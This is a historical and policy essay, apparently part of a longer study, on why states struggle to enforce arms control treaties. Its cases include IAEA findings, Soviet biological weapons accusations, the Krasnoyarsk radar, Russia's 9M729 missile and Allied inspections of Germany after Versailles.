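Under the IAEA's statute, the agency's Board of Governors "shall report" any finding of "non-compliance" to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The standard inspection agreement with each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses "may" instead of "shall". In practice the board has discretion, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), which Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspectorate, wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Officials who want to avoid a referral can make this easier by describing the violation without using the term "non-compliance".

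In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had secretly used lasers to enrich a few milligrams of uranium in 2000. The disclosure came with South Korea's first declaration under an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. South Korea had also failed to report work on converting uranium and separating plutonium. In September the agency's Director General called these failures "a matter of serious concern" but did not call them non-compliance. A written report in November found no sign that the experiments had continued. The board made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

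Nobody disputed the facts, since South Korea had supplied many of them. In the eight cases that reached the board up to 2020, its language matched the evidence only loosely.

| State | What the agency reported | The board's position | Referral to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Undeclared nuclear activities | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Romania, 1992 | Small-scale plutonium work in 1985 | Chair noted non-compliance by the former regime | For information only |
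| North Korea, 1993 | Inconsistent declarations, refusal of a special inspection | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | Undeclared work on enrichment for more than a decade | Non-compliance | For information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared enrichment, conversion and plutonium work | Serious concern | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures to report material and facilities | Serious concern | No |
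| Iran, 2003–2006 | Many failures to report material and activities | Non-compliance, after two years | Yes |
| Syria, 2008–2011 | A destroyed building that was "very likely" a reactor | Non-compliance, after almost three years | Yes |

The most revealing comparison is between Romania and South Korea. Both had done laboratory-scale nuclear work, stopped it, and reported it themselves. The IAEA Board of Governors found Romania in noncompliance and made a harmless referral to the Security Council, but it did neither for South Korea. The most likely explanation is that the finding on Romania hurt nobody, because the blame fell on a dictatorship that Romanians had already overthrown. South Korea was a close ally of the United States, and a referral would have put it before the Security Council alongside North Korea.

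The mild response had merits. South Korea had come forward under an agreement that the agency wanted other countries to sign, and punishing it might have discouraged them from disclosing violations. By 2007 the agency was able to conclude that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But the response was inconsistent with how the board later treated Iran. Although the agency's 2003 reports on Iran had also avoided the word "noncompliance", using phrases such as "failures to report", the board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 and again in 2025. Any state in Iran's position could ask why South Korea had avoided the same finding.

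According to UNIDIR's account, no member state openly challenged the agency's technical findings in any of the eight cases, even when members disagreed about what to do. Heinonen spent 27 years at the agency and is not a neutral judge of its work, but the record suggests that a respected inspectorate can settle the facts, leaving members to argue about how to classify them. In Syria's case, "very likely" was enough for a finding, although the board had failed to agree on any resolution when it first discussed the evidence in 2008.

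### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

An accusation by one government is less persuasive than a judgement by an impartial body. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, argue for such a body and point out that accusations usually come from unfriendly countries. But the best evidence often belongs to intelligence agencies. If they show a photograph or an intercepted message, the violator may learn how they got it and close off the source, but everyone else has to take their word if they keep it secret. The United States shared its evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile with some NATO allies but not with Russia or the public.

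International inspectorates have this problem too. The IAEA has no spies or spy satellites, and finding a hidden facility usually takes both. After Iraq concealed a nuclear programme from the IAEA, the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked member states to share their intelligence. The agency must also keep much of what it learns confidential, so its members, too, take some things on trust. The United States has more of this evidence than any other country and has been reluctant to let international bodies judge that evidence. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, it insisted that members of the new organisation should not vote on whether a state was complying.

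Two American accusations that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention show what can happen when outsiders cannot check compliance. The convention bans the development and production of biological weapons and toxins but has no inspectors.

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The United States accused Laotian and Vietnamese forces of using a poison supplied by the Soviet Union against the Hmong people of Laos, and later in Cambodia. The physical evidence was a small number of samples in which a laboratory had found fungal toxins. The rest of the evidence was testimony from refugees, who described a yellow rain that made people ill, and intelligence that outsiders could not examine.

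Other scientists found that the yellow spots were full of pollen and suggested they were wild bee droppings. Government laboratories in Britain and the United States tested further samples and could not confirm the toxins. UN inspectors might have settled the question, but they could not get access to the area. GCSP concluded in 2007 that nobody had presented convincing proof and that the controversy was still unresolved. By then the accusation had lost most of its supporters outside the US government, which never withdrew it.

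The other accusation was correct. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, which was plausible because livestock get anthrax naturally and people can catch it by eating them. Some prominent Western scientists accepted this explanation. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin said the cause was a leak from a biological weapons facility and admitted that the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for years.

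American and Russian scientists later found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the military compound at the time, a pattern that infected meat could not explain. Investigators could have found this pattern in 1979 if the Soviet authorities had let them interview the families.

The same government had made both charges under the same treaty within about two years, and it sounded equally sure of each. Other countries had no good way to tell which one to believe. Once the samples from Southeast Asia began to fail as evidence, anyone who preferred not to believe the charge about Sverdlovsk had a reason to discount it. When a government makes a mistaken accusation, other countries may also doubt its successors, as American officials found after US claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003 proved wrong.

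Still, better evidence probably would not have ended the Soviet programme much sooner. The convention's only means of enforcement was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow continued the programme for more than a decade while under suspicion. The admission came only after the Soviet state collapsed, which fits Roberts's observation that violators have rarely returned to compliance without a change of government.

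### When better evidence settled the argument

Evidence has worked best when a measurement could answer the question and both governments wanted it answered. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. American experts, judging by their experience in Nevada, concluded that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. European experts, using similar seismic records, thought the tests had stayed within it. They disagreed because Nevada's young, geologically active rock absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the older, more stable rock under the Soviet test site, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger seismic signal at the Soviet site.

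In 1988 the two governments carried out one explosion in each country and measured both with equipment at the site, which gave them known explosions to check the distant readings against. Both considered the experiment a success and then negotiated rules for measuring future tests on site. They had argued about the supposed violations for years and could have done this experiment much earlier if they had wanted to.

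A smaller scare ended similarly. In August 1997 seismic stations detected a tremor under the Kara Sea, near Russia's northern test site, and some people feared a secret nuclear test. American and Russian officials consulted each other, obtained more data and concluded that it was an earthquake. By contrast, nobody has resolved the case of a flash that an American satellite recorded south of Africa in September 1979. It looked like a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but no seismic or radioactive traces turned up to confirm it. Almost thirty years later, GCSP found no agreed explanation.

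At Krasnoyarsk, public evidence affected a government that did not want to accept it. Anyone with a map could see that the radar was too far from the Soviet border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed, and in 1987 let three members of the US Congress visit, hoping to prove this. The visitors largely agreed that the radar would be no use for directing a missile defence, but they also doubted that it was much use for tracking satellites. Soviet representatives eventually had to concede the second point in the treaty's joint commission.

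Podvig and Woolf credit the visit with moving the dispute forward, because it gave the public a technical assessment and both governments a shared set of facts. Yet Mikhail Gorbachev did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989, two years later. He wanted the START treaty, then under negotiation, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve it while the dispute remained open.

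## What holds a government back at home?

American domestic politics helped persuade Gorbachev to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the Senate could block a treaty he wanted. More often, domestic politics weakens the injured side's response. A president who announces a violation gives the treaty's opponents an argument, commits the government to an expensive response and puts other dealings with the violator at risk. Some officials will therefore have a reason to wait, even when nobody doubts the evidence.

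Iklé described several of these reasons in 1961. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, restated them in a 1983 article that the national security adviser recommended to President Reagan. The article is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop thought that arms control with Moscow had failed, so his view of its supporters' motives warrants some caution. But the mechanisms he describes are plausible whatever one thinks of the treaties.

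### Leaders with something to lose

Politicians who negotiated or campaigned for a treaty have staked their reputations on it. If they announce that the other side is cheating, they may look naive to voters. They can also tell themselves that the evidence would not convince the public unless the violator confessed.

A leader who announces a violation also has to propose a policy that makes up for it, and that policy will almost certainly cost more and sound more frightening than carrying on as before. Iklé's example was the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who admitted that fear of losing an election had stopped him from acknowledging Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty. A leader can avoid this problem by calling the violation insignificant.

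Governments also want other things from the violator. During talks, officials can say that "this is not a good time" for an accusation, but Wallop asks when a good time would be. Each delay makes the next one easier to defend, because the violator's arsenal grows in the meantime and good relations with it start to seem more valuable.

Accusing the other side of breaking the last agreement also makes it awkward for a government to seek public support for new talks, because it has to present that side as a partner that will keep a bargain. The Reagan administration maintained both positions for most of its time in office, although Wallop thought that a democracy could not do so for long.

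### Agencies, legislatures and industries

A government's departments often want different things. Roberts observes that officials sometimes seem to cooperate better with their counterparts abroad than with each other. In 1986 the Defense Department and the US arms control agency wanted to answer Soviet violations by abandoning the limits in SALT II, which the United States was observing although it had never ratified the treaty. The State Department opposed this. Reagan abandoned the limits, but promised not to deploy more strategic launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. According to Koch and colleagues, White House decisions on Soviet violations tended to be compromises between State and Defense. Such a compromise has to satisfy two departments, and its effect on the violator can become a secondary concern.

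Legislatures can influence a response through their power over treaties and spending. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so an administration seeking approval for a new treaty has a motive to keep quiet about violations of an old one. Congress also controls the money for new weapons, and some legislators will see building one in response to an illegal weapon as the end of the treaty, even if it is the obvious reply. In November 2018, when the Trump administration was preparing to answer a Russian missile with an American one, several senators introduced a bill to withhold the money until the administration had, among other things, found an ally formally willing to host the missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes this bill and several measures that pressed for a stronger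 response, including a law that required the president to determine whether Russia was in material breach.

Industries resist sanctions because the costs fall on a few firms that notice them, while the benefits are spread across a population that mostly does not. The clearest American example comes from outside arms control. President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan, and American farmers lost a large customer. Reagan, a much harsher critic of Moscow, lifted the embargo in April 1981 while Soviet troops were still fighting there. This obstacle hardly arose in the two disputes described below, because the United States never tried broad sanctions. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that senior officials even considered economic sanctions over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 2017 the United States directed its economic measures at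 organisations that had helped make the Russian missile.

### Prosecutors and defenders

Cold War arguments about arms control divided many Americans into two camps, which Roberts describes at their extremes. One camp considered arms control a dangerous delusion and expected dictatorships to cheat, so it took every violation as proof that it was right. The other believed the accusers were exaggerating marginal problems in bad faith to bring down the treaties, so it ignored their accusations. Each camp gave the other good reasons for its suspicions. Few people were left to argue for keeping a treaty while punishing the violator, the combination that enforcement depends on.

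Wallop's article gives an example from SALT II, which allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in measures such as length or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can carry), but nobody could call the difference a violation until the twelfth test flight. In 1983 the Soviet Union was testing two missiles that looked new. Senator James McClure called this a violation, and Senator Joseph Biden replied that McClure was "simply and flatly inaccurate". Biden had the better legal argument, because there had been only three tests. But the second missile's throw-weight differed by more than 200 percent from that of any similar Soviet missile, and nine more flights would not bring it within the 5 percent limit.

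Wallop complained that such arguments left senators accusing or defending Moscow and distracted them from what the missiles could do militarily. He had a point, though he doubted that any treaty with Moscow could help.

### The radar

American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began. Former Soviet officials have said that their first choice was Norilsk, a site in the far north that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have allowed, but building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. They knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, and they expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

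The treaty had a rule about radars because a large radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. Such a radar takes five to seven years to build, so its construction would be an early sign that such a defence was coming. Assessments of this radar differed. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main purpose was to detect and track incoming missiles, filling the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Some Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for guiding interceptors. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for that role and conclude that the United States needed no military measures to offset its benefits.

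The Reagan administration nevertheless acted quickly. It raised the radar in the treaty's joint commission within a few months, and in January 1984 it published a finding that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty. A year later it dropped the qualifier. Several of the usual obstacles were missing. Reagan had not negotiated the ABM Treaty and had little reason to protect its reputation. He could also use evidence of Soviet cheating to argue for his own missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

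The administration was much more cautious about punishment. Its main response to Soviet violations, in May 1986, consisted largely of weapons programmes it already wanted, together with the decision on SALT II, and none of it was specific to the radar. In 1988 officials in the Defense Secretary's office wanted to declare a material breach as a step towards ending the treaty. The State Department objected, and the White House said only that the radar would "continue to raise the issues of material breach" until the matter was resolved.

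Washington kept demanding that the Soviet Union demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar down to its foundations, and refused every alternative Moscow offered. In 1985 Moscow offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow said were also illegal. Podvig and Woolf think this counter-accusation had some technical merit. Washington answered that it was only modernising radars the treaty already permitted. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to remove the Krasnoyarsk equipment if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty, and later offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research.

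The Reagan administration could not always count on support at home. Three members of Congress who visited the Soviet radar site at Krasnoyarsk in 1987 argued that the radar was not yet a violation because construction was at too early a stage. Koch and colleagues reply that the rule was meant to apply before such radars worked.

In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a "clear violation". He blamed the military and claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. This is hard to believe, since in November 1987 he had signed a memorandum listing possible compromises over the radar. But the story let the leadership back down without blaming itself, and it suited a government that was trying to get more control over its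 armed forces.

The threat to withhold new treaties was less firm than it sounded. In March 1987 the administration declared that compliance with old agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the radar still standing. In August 1988 it said the radar made a START treaty impossible. By 1990, after Gorbachev's concession, it had privately decided to sign START as long as the demolition was making reasonable progress. The Senate gave no formal warning until November 1991, when it said it would take the state of the radar into account in considering START. American officials who told Moscow in the 1980s that the Senate would be difficult were therefore making a prediction, which was believable because the Senate had never approved SALT II.

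By 1992, relations had improved so much that the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left of the radar into a furniture factory.

### The missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspections ended in May 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own satellites and sensors. The treaty did not ban missiles on ships and aircraft, and it allowed the parties to test such missiles on land from a fixed launcher.

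Russia exploited this exception, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 briefing (Office of the Director of National Intelligence). Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range army missile. The violation was clear only to someone who could show that both tests used the same missile. *Revealed* (The Diplomat, 2018) points out that this partly explains why the Obama administration did not publish a "smoking gun".

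The tests began in 2008. The administration told members of Congress about its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in May 2013, briefed NATO in January 2014 and published a finding in July 2014. Two senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, testified that the early tests could have been of a legal sea-launched or air-launched missile, and that the government learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

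The Congressional Research Service says analysts probably needed more than a few flights to be confident. The senators' suspicion rests only on timing, and it doesn't explain why the administration waited until 2013 to confront Moscow, more than two years after the Senate vote. Both explanations could be true, though, since officials who are waiting for better evidence may also be relieved to wait.

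Once the talks began, they made no progress. A former American negotiator recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) raising the missile more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016 without getting the Russians to acknowledge that it existed. Either party could convene the treaty's joint commission, but it had not met since 2000 and did not discuss the missile until November 2016. Washington gave Moscow the coordinates of tests, the names of companies involved and the designation of the launcher vehicle, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Podvig and Woolf describe this approach as piecemeal and opaque. They add that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation, even as an accident, before the two sides discussed a remedy, but Russia's leaders were not ready to do so.

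Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the United States named it, Russia said that the 9M729 existed but had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. By late 2018, Russia had still not answered questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher.

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. It said that target rockets used in American missile defence tests were banned missiles, that armed drones were cruise missiles, and that launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The first two complaints were weak. The treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages for research, and drones, unlike cruise missiles, fly home after releasing their weapons. The complaint about the launchers was stronger, because the US Navy fires Tomahawks from a very similar launcher, the Mk 41. The United States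 said that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment, but an outside observer might not be able to tell. The Congressional Research Service thought that the launchers were legal but that Washington might do well to reassure Russia about them.

Russia had raised concerns about the drones and target rockets as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent all of its accusations in response to the American finding. *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019), by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, dates Russia's accusation about the launchers to 28 July 2014, the same month as the American finding.

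Congress could not agree on an answer either. In 2014 the House of Representatives wanted to declare Russia in material breach, but in the final law Congress said that keeping the treaty was in the national interest. The defence bill for 2018 ordered the Pentagon to start developing a ground-launched missile and authorised $58 million for military responses. It left out a House proposal to end the treaty's ban in American law if the president made a finding against Russia.

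NATO's European members were within range of the missile, yet they were slower than Washington to say that Russia had broken the treaty. At their 2014 summit they called on Russia to preserve the treaty, and in late 2017 they asked it to address their concerns. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 20 October President Trump announced that the United States would leave, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's. On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers stated without qualification that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Coats had published new details a few days earlier, which may have helped persuade them. But the United States had already decided to leave, and an ally that expressed doubt would have helped Russia blame Washington.

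The last talks took place in Geneva in January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the missile if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials replied that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy it. After nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings, the White House (2019) said, "Violations must have consequences". On 2 February both countries suspended their participation and the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

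Americans then argued about who was to blame. In reactions collected by the Arms Control Association (2019), the House Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, said he did not think the United States had pulled out, because Russia had never abided by the treaty. Another statement accused the Trump administration of playing into Putin's hands.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First American evidence | July 1983 | 2008 |
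| Raised with Moscow | 1983 | May 2013 |
| Public finding | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| First discussion in the treaty's commission | 1983 | November 2016 |
| Outsiders see the object | 1987, during a visit to the site | January 2019, the missile's canister only |
| Admission | October 1989 | None |
| Result | Soviet Union agrees to dismantle the radar | Treaty ends on 2 August 2019 |

### Why one dispute ended better

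Podvig and Woolf emphasise that the two governments agreed on a set of facts about Krasnoyarsk but never agreed about what the 9M729 had done. This mattered to allies and journalists, who could not check a missile's range on a map. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia's leaders could find out how far their own missile had flown, and the Soviet government held out for two years after the congressional visit had undermined its story.

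Gorbachev also wanted different things from the government that had started building the radar. Besides START, he wanted lower military spending and better relations with the West. He also wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, which stood in the way of SDI, and the radar gave the treaty's American opponents their best argument for ending it. If the former officials are right about Norilsk, the Soviet Union had gained only a cheaper building site from the violation.

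Russia, by contrast, had disliked the INF Treaty for years. In 2007 its defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (Rose, 2017) suggests that rivalry within the armed forces also played a part, because the navy and air force were getting intermediate-range cruise missiles and the army probably wanted its own.

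This also explains why Congress had leverage in one case but not the other. After the 2014 finding, members of Congress called on Obama to make no further nuclear reductions until Russia complied. The threat resembled the earlier one about START, but this time Moscow was not asking for what Congress threatened to withhold. Russia's leaders had already shown little interest in further arms control with Obama.

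Gorbachev's rise probably did more than American firmness to resolve the Krasnoyarsk case, although Koch and colleagues give firmness most of the credit and put his rise second. Washington was just as firm with his two predecessors, though for less than two years, and got nothing. It also got nothing in Geneva in 2019, when it firmly demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Firmness does explain why Gorbachev gave up the whole radar, since he had first offered several half-measures. His rise alone was not enough, because he defended the radar for more than four years.

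Two cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly, especially since the causes affected one another. The Senate's power over START became useful only after a new leadership changed what the Soviet Union wanted. The best single explanation is that in 1989 Moscow valued what it stood to lose more than it valued the radar. In 2019 it had no comparable reason to give up the missile. By then the United States also had a new president who was much more sceptical of arms control, and neither government was trying very hard to save the INF Treaty.

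### Was it right to wait?

The case for restraint over Krasnoyarsk is that a harsher response would have destroyed the treaty the United States was trying to enforce. If Reagan had declared a material breach in 1988 and then ended the ABM Treaty, Gorbachev would have had no treaty to save by demolishing the radar, and START would have been harder to finish. Podvig and Woolf credit the United States with protecting a young disarmament process by staying in the treaty. Waiting also carried little risk, because the radar was unfinished and of doubtful military use.

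The restraint applied only to the punishment. Podvig and Woolf think the demand for complete demolition may have been too harsh, but that holding to it probably helped save the ABM Treaty and get the INF and START treaties ratified. Koch and colleagues, however, doubt that the ABM Treaty did much for American security.

There is a strong case that delay rewarded Russia for violating the INF Treaty. Russia finished flight tests of the banned missile by 2015, reportedly began deploying it in December 2016 and had several battalions of them by late 2018. The United States obeyed the ban throughout. Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, believed Russia aimed to keep the United States constrained "while it quietly built and deployed" its own force. In the end the United States gave notice of withdrawal, so Russia got its missile without having to leave the treaty first.

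Defenders of the slower approach can answer some of this. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis said the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. If the United States had left the treaty in 2014, Russia could have deployed the missile openly, and Washington would have had to justify its withdrawal to allies who were not yet sure of the facts. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that Russia had not begun to deploy the missile because the United States had exposed the programme. Russia deployed it about a year later, so exposure delayed deployment only briefly, if at all.

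These arguments justify the years that analysts spent working out what they were looking at. An accusation based on one or two flights could have collapsed, as the one about yellow rain did. It is harder to justify the gap of more than two years between the public finding and the first commission meeting, or the wait of more than three years to name a missile whose name Russia already knew. The treaty allowed research, so the Pentagon could also have begun researching a missile of its own in 2014, but the Trump administration announced such research only in December 2017.

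NATO had obtained the INF Treaty in a similar way. In 1979 it decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, because most of its members doubted that Moscow would give up its missiles unless it faced a comparable threat. The policy worked, but it did serious political damage to the governments that carried it out. In October 1983 nearly three million people across Europe protested against the missiles. In June 2019, with the INF Treaty about to end, NATO's defence ministers confirmed that they had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

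## Why do allies and coalitions struggle to act together?

A government that has settled its internal disagreements may still need help from other countries. Sanctions do little if the violator can buy the same goods elsewhere, and new missiles may have to be based on an ally's territory. Allies can be slow to agree even when they are in danger themselves. NATO's European members, for example, were slow to agree about Russia's 9M729 missile, even though it threatened them.

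### What divides a coalition

A violation rarely threatens every partner equally. Roberts noticed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, while East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Partners also differ in how much they stand to lose by responding. A country that sells the violator nothing loses little by banning trade with it. China, by contrast, borders North Korea, and Koch and colleagues think it cared more about preventing the North Korean government's collapse than about enforcing sanctions strictly.

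Even partners with identical interests may fail to act, because each does best if the others do the enforcing. Suppose Arden, its ally Corrin and two other countries could impose sanctions on Belmark over its illegal launchers. Each country that joins loses 5 units of trade, and its sanctions give all four countries 2 units of safety each. If all four join, each gains 8 units of safety, for a net gain of 3. But a country that stays out while the other three enforce gains 6 units of safety without losing any trade, and may pick up some of the trade they gave up. Each country therefore has a reason to leave enforcement to the others, and if all four do so, Belmark keeps its launchers.

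Now suppose that Arden gains 6 units instead of 2 from each country's sanctions because it is Belmark's neighbour. It will impose sanctions even if nobody else does, and its allies will benefit without imposing any themselves. But one country's sanctions may not be enough to change Belmark's mind. Roberts found that multilateral arms control depends in practice on a few especially interested states, above all the United States, to get the others to act.

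Partners also judge the same evidence differently, as Arden and Corrin did, and past mistakes make this worse. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and then could not persuade critics that the factory had been doing weapons work. By 2001, according to Roberts, many friendly governments considered Washington chronically unreliable at finding and sharing evidence of violations.

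A violator can exploit all these differences by offering one partner a separate deal, such as an oil contract or a limit on the weapon that partner fears most. The offer only has to be worth more to that partner than its share of the benefits from a joint response that may never happen. A partner that expects another to accept a similar offer has even less reason to refuse.

### Germany under inspection, 1919–1927

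The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. It also barred German forces from the Rhineland, the area west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide on the east bank. Allied troops occupied part of this area. Inspectors could go "to any point whatever in German territory" (State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). The United States had helped write these terms, but the Senate rejected the treaty, so enforcement depended mainly on Britain and France.

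According to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), about 400 Allied officers carried out 33,381 inspections in Germany. They helped disarm the country, which by the spring of 1922 had destroyed almost 6 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. They also found deliberate concealment, including 600 artillery barrels hidden at a single plant in Saxony. Because officials would not cooperate, the inspectors paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of whatever was found.

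Some of the most important work was out of their reach. The army's General Staff, which the treaty had abolished, continued under the name "Troops Office". The arms firm Krupp developed guns and tanks in Sweden, which the treaty did not clearly forbid. German crews trained at secret bases in the Soviet Union with tanks and aircraft that they could not legally have at home.

Britain and France wanted different things from the treaty. France had suffered enormous losses in a war fought largely on its soil and wanted to keep Germany weak for as long as possible. Britain wanted a stable Germany that would not turn communist, and suspected France of trying to dominate the continent. Many people in Britain also came to think the terms were too harsh. So a violation that France considered serious could seem trivial to Britain.

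Germany gave in to pressure when Britain and France acted together. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and Germany quickly accepted their demands and sped up its disarmament. In January 1923 France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr, without Britain, because Germany had not paid its reparations. In response, Germany refused to cooperate with French and Belgian inspectors, and inspections almost stopped for the rest of the year. Koch and colleagues think this experience left France feeling unable to act without Britain.

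In 1923 the Allied governments also changed how the inspectors made decisions. The military commission had decided by majority, with France holding four of the nine votes. The governments now required unanimity, mainly because Britain thought the commission was too close to French policy. British officers could then block any inspection they considered unnecessary, and Tanner reports that the commission's work slowed considerably.

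After the Ruhr crisis the Allies ordered a general inspection, which took five months and more than 2,000 visits. Inspectors found that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases. The remaining problems included the General Staff, a police force that resembled a reserve army, and arms factories that had not switched to civilian work. The Allies responded by keeping their troops in the northern Rhineland after January 1925, when they had been expected to leave. Both governments could support this because it required no new action from either.

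Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, then offered a different bargain, a pact to guarantee the borders of western Europe, which the governments agreed at Locarno in October 1925. The pact addressed France's main fear, and Britain welcomed a settlement that brought Germany back among the great powers. Neither country made the pact conditional on German disarmament. In late January 1926, French officials pointed to an inspectors' report that Germany had not carried out the required reforms of its army, police and factories. Germany replied that it had settled most of the points or soon would, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Disarmament* (1926). Allied troops had left the northern Rhineland within days.

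In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported, using information from German socialists, that the German military had made warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors, who left on 31 January 1927. One last compromise, described in *Historic Scene*, let Germany keep some fortifications in the east. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French officer in charge of enforcing the military terms, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* called this untrue and said Foch knew it better than anyone, but argued that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

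The inspectors' final report went to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, in July 1927 and stayed in its archives. In November 1933, more than nine months after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, a member of the British Parliament asked for the report to be published. The minister Anthony Eden replied that this was a matter for the League (Hansard (1933)). Later that week, a press report headed *Germany's Obligations* described extracts that had come out through a Belgian senator. The extracts listed hidden weapons, new fortifications, a militarised police force and military training for young people.

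There were reasonable arguments for ending the inspections. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of Germany's secret training, because even a full mobilisation would have produced fewer men than France already had in uniform, and without heavy weapons. The inspections also let foreign officers search any factory, which humiliated many Germans and helped nationalists win support. Koch and colleagues give more weight to the violations, which together laid the foundations for rearmament in the 1930s. These views are compatible, because the German army could have been harmless in 1927 and still designed for rapid expansion.

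The Allies handed monitoring to the League, which could order an investigation by majority vote but never did. They could have overlooked small violations and still kept some way of noticing larger ones. When the last occupying troops left in 1930, the Allies also lost the only threat that had reliably worked.

### Germany rearms openly, 1935–1936

In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany would bring back conscription, build an army of 500,000 men and have an air force. Britain and France protested but did nothing else. A month earlier they had offered to replace the Versailles limits with a treaty that gave all sides equal forces, so Hitler had good reason to expect nothing more than a protest.

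In April the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, Italy, and agreed to oppose any further German attempt to change the treaty. In June Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany, which allowed the German fleet to grow to 35 percent of the British fleet's tonnage. The deal accepted Germany's illegal submarines and broke up the three governments' united front.

The agreement seemed sensible to the British government. Nobody was going to stop German rearmament by force, so limiting the part that most threatened Britain seemed better than having no limit. But the agreement did nothing for France, which had to worry about the German army, and it showed Hitler that violating a treaty could get him a better one.

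In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland. This violated Locarno as well as Versailles, so Germany could no longer argue that it was only rejecting terms the victors had imposed. France appeared ready to use force, but only if Britain joined. Britain suggested that the League should handle the matter. Both governments, especially France's, greatly overestimated Germany's strength, and Hitler encouraged them to do so.

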